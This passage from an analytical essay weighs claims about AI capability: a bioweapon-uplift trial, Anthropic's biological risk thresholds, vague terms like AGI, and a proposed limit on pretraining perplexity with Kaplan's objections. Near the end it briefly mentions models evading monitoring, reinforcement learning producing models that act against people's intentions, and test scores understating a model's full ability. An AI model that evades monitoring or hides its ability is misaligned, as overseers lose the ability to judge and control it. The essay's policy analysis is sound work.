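| Completing all three core tasks | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
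| Succeeding at a typical task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The intervals come from separate calculations and have the same upper end by coincidence. Both make it unlikely that AI multiplied beginners' success by more than about 2.6, so a fivefold or tenfold increase would be very surprising. Both are also consistent with a doubling, no effect, or a small reduction.

"No significant difference" is therefore weaker reassurance than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they found was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An observer who thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and then learned only that the result was not significant, should be about 60% confident that there was no effect. A trial would need about 250 people in each group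 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and people with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them.

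The trial also exposed a problem with the threshold, because Anthropic never said how much help would count as "significantly" assisting someone. If a 1.4-fold improvement is enough, the models of mid-2025 may well have crossed the threshold, but if it takes a fivefold improvement, they almost certainly had not. Anthropic blamed its zone of ambiguity on the immature science of testing models, but some of the ambiguity comes from the wording, and the company could remove that part by choosing a number.

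Results like these date quickly. By the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, in February 2026, Anthropic had released more capable models, and the company gave this delay as one reason laboratory evidence remained ambiguous. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Beginners may also get better at using AI, but a real attempt could be harder than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The results for people without AI should stay useful for longer, because they show how hard the work is without help.

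### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological weapons risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says a model reaches the lower one if it can meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom someone would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of the higher one.

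In November 2026 it decided that the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. If each version is only slightly better than the last, a company can learn from small errors, but one large jump could take a model past the threshold before anyone had designed a test hard enough to detect it.

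Anthropic's wording makes its caution hard to compare over time. In 2025, it applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it was uncertain whether the model was below a threshold. In September 2026, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below a threshold despite "some uncertainty". The company may have been much more confident the second time, but outsiders cannot tell without a probability. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also list updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research. Such changes can be improvements, but frequent ones make it harder to hold a company to its commitments.

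Anthropic has found a better compromise on access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos. This makes the precaution less of a hindrance to beneficial research without requiring the company to settle exactly how dangerous the model is.

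### General intelligence, superintelligence and "the wall"

Uncertainty about what models can do is harder to analyse when the terms used to describe ability have no fixed meaning. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI whose lowest level, "emerging", already included ChatGPT. Someone could therefore have correctly said that year either that AGI had arrived or that it was far away, depending on the definition.

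"Superintelligence" is also used inconsistently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, but others apply it to systems that exceed people in only one. Small changes in definition can have large effects on forecasts, as they did when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about occupations instead of tasks.

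Sceptics can be just as vague. Someone who says that AI has "hit a wall" or cannot do "real work" can dismiss any new achievement as not real work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims of exponential progress and claims of a wall share a flaw. Both require a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but AI ability has no such scale.

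More specific measures help, though they cannot provide that scale. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

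A promoter could say that success had risen more than sixteenfold, and a sceptic that the model still failed on 58.7% of projects and that failures had fallen by only about 40%. Both would be correct, but as Lewis's argument implies, none of these figures shows how much more intelligent AI had become. The index does show that anyone who said in 2025 that AI agents would still be failing at nearly all such work a year later was wrong.

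A model can also score high on average and still be unreliable. Suppose it answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are independent, it will answer a given question correctly ten times in a row only about 74% of the time, and will complete a task of twenty equally easy steps without an error only about 54% of the time. A test that also reports results over repeated tries is therefore more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model.

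Researchers can also use measures of ability to test whether progress is speeding up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI researchers fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. They found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. This is much more informative than debating the word "exponential", although each measure covers only part of what people mean by ability.

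### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a single number to limit AI development. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for solving problems and behaving well.

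If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The average loss over a text is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.9 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, because *e* to the power 0.9 is about 2.5. At 0.7, the equivalent number of tokens is about 2.

OpenAI published pretraining scores for 13 of its models, which made it possible to test the claim that pretraining had hit a "wall". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. People who said that pretraining had stalled therefore had a point, but AI as a whole had not stalled, because models kept improving through the later stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining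 loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity (lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also concludes that pretraining is now improving. OpenAI measured the scores on a small sample of its own code, so the exact rates could be misleading.

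In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued for making perplexity a shared basis for safety standards. He expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but added, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be." He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better.

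This argument for alarm is mostly complete. Pachocki named a measure, a danger zone and the kind of progress that would justify going further, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. He did not set a limit or explain why 0.7 is more dangerous than 0.75. The choice of limit matters because, at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a developer would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks.

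Developers would also need to measure loss in the same way. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noting that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve it, as long as everyone used the same text.

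### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The measure misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

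| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Companies could also cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice this, but could miss a subtler change.

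Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit could make AI more dangerous, whereas the other two objections show only that it might not work well.

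Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would still do good. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the proposal leaves out progress after pretraining, and they reply that other limits could cover that progress later. They worry more that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it ended. They would prefer to restrict that research as well, and have a third party judge whether companies comply.

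Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than text prediction is, but they are harder to measure, and a company may be unable to say whether a model has crossed the line, as Anthropic found with biology. Pachocki's measure, loss, gives a clearer result but is less relevant to those fears. Using both would make sense, with loss as an early warning that triggers the slower and more relevant tests.

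### Scoring the claims about ability

The symbols have the same meanings as before:

| Claim | Specification | Size | Symmetry | Resolution | Stability | Consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: we cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs stronger safeguards | partly | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026: ambiguity is a reason to restructure the policy | partly | no | partly | partly | no | ? | partly |
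| Williams and Freund: an honest, weaker policy is better than an empty promise | partly | no | yes | partly | ? | ? | partly |
| Mowshowitz: the new policy commits Anthropic to almost nothing | partly | no | partly | yes | ? | ? | — |
| Hong and colleagues: mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | — |
| Anthropic, November 2026: Claude Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold | partly | ? | ? | partly | partly | ? | partly |
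| Promoters: AGI is close (undefined) | no | no | no | no | ? | ? | — |
| Sceptics: AI has hit a wall (undefined) | no | no | no | no | ? | ? | — |
| Pachocki: limit perplexity until monitoring improves | partly | no | partly | yes | ? | partly | partly |
| Kaplan: loss alone is a poor limit | yes | yes | partly | partly | ? | partly | partly |

Anthropic's May 2025 decision passes the consistency test because the company acted on its stated doubt and accepted extra costs. Its February 2026 argument fails the stability test because the company changed what would follow from an ambiguous result after the results had become ambiguous. Mowshowitz passes the resolution test because he said what would change his mind: a clear statement that Anthropic cannot alter a commitment without a slower, defined procedure.

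Hong and colleagues do well on symmetry and stability because they registered their main measure before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. They lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial, but they still didn't know who had used AI. Pachocki gets "partly" for consistency because he published figures that help OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI has not bound itself to a limit. Kaplan gets the same score because Anthropic published its own curve and, according to Faisal, delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Kaplan also gets "partly" for symmetry because companies could manipulate his preferred measures too, for example by making little effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test.
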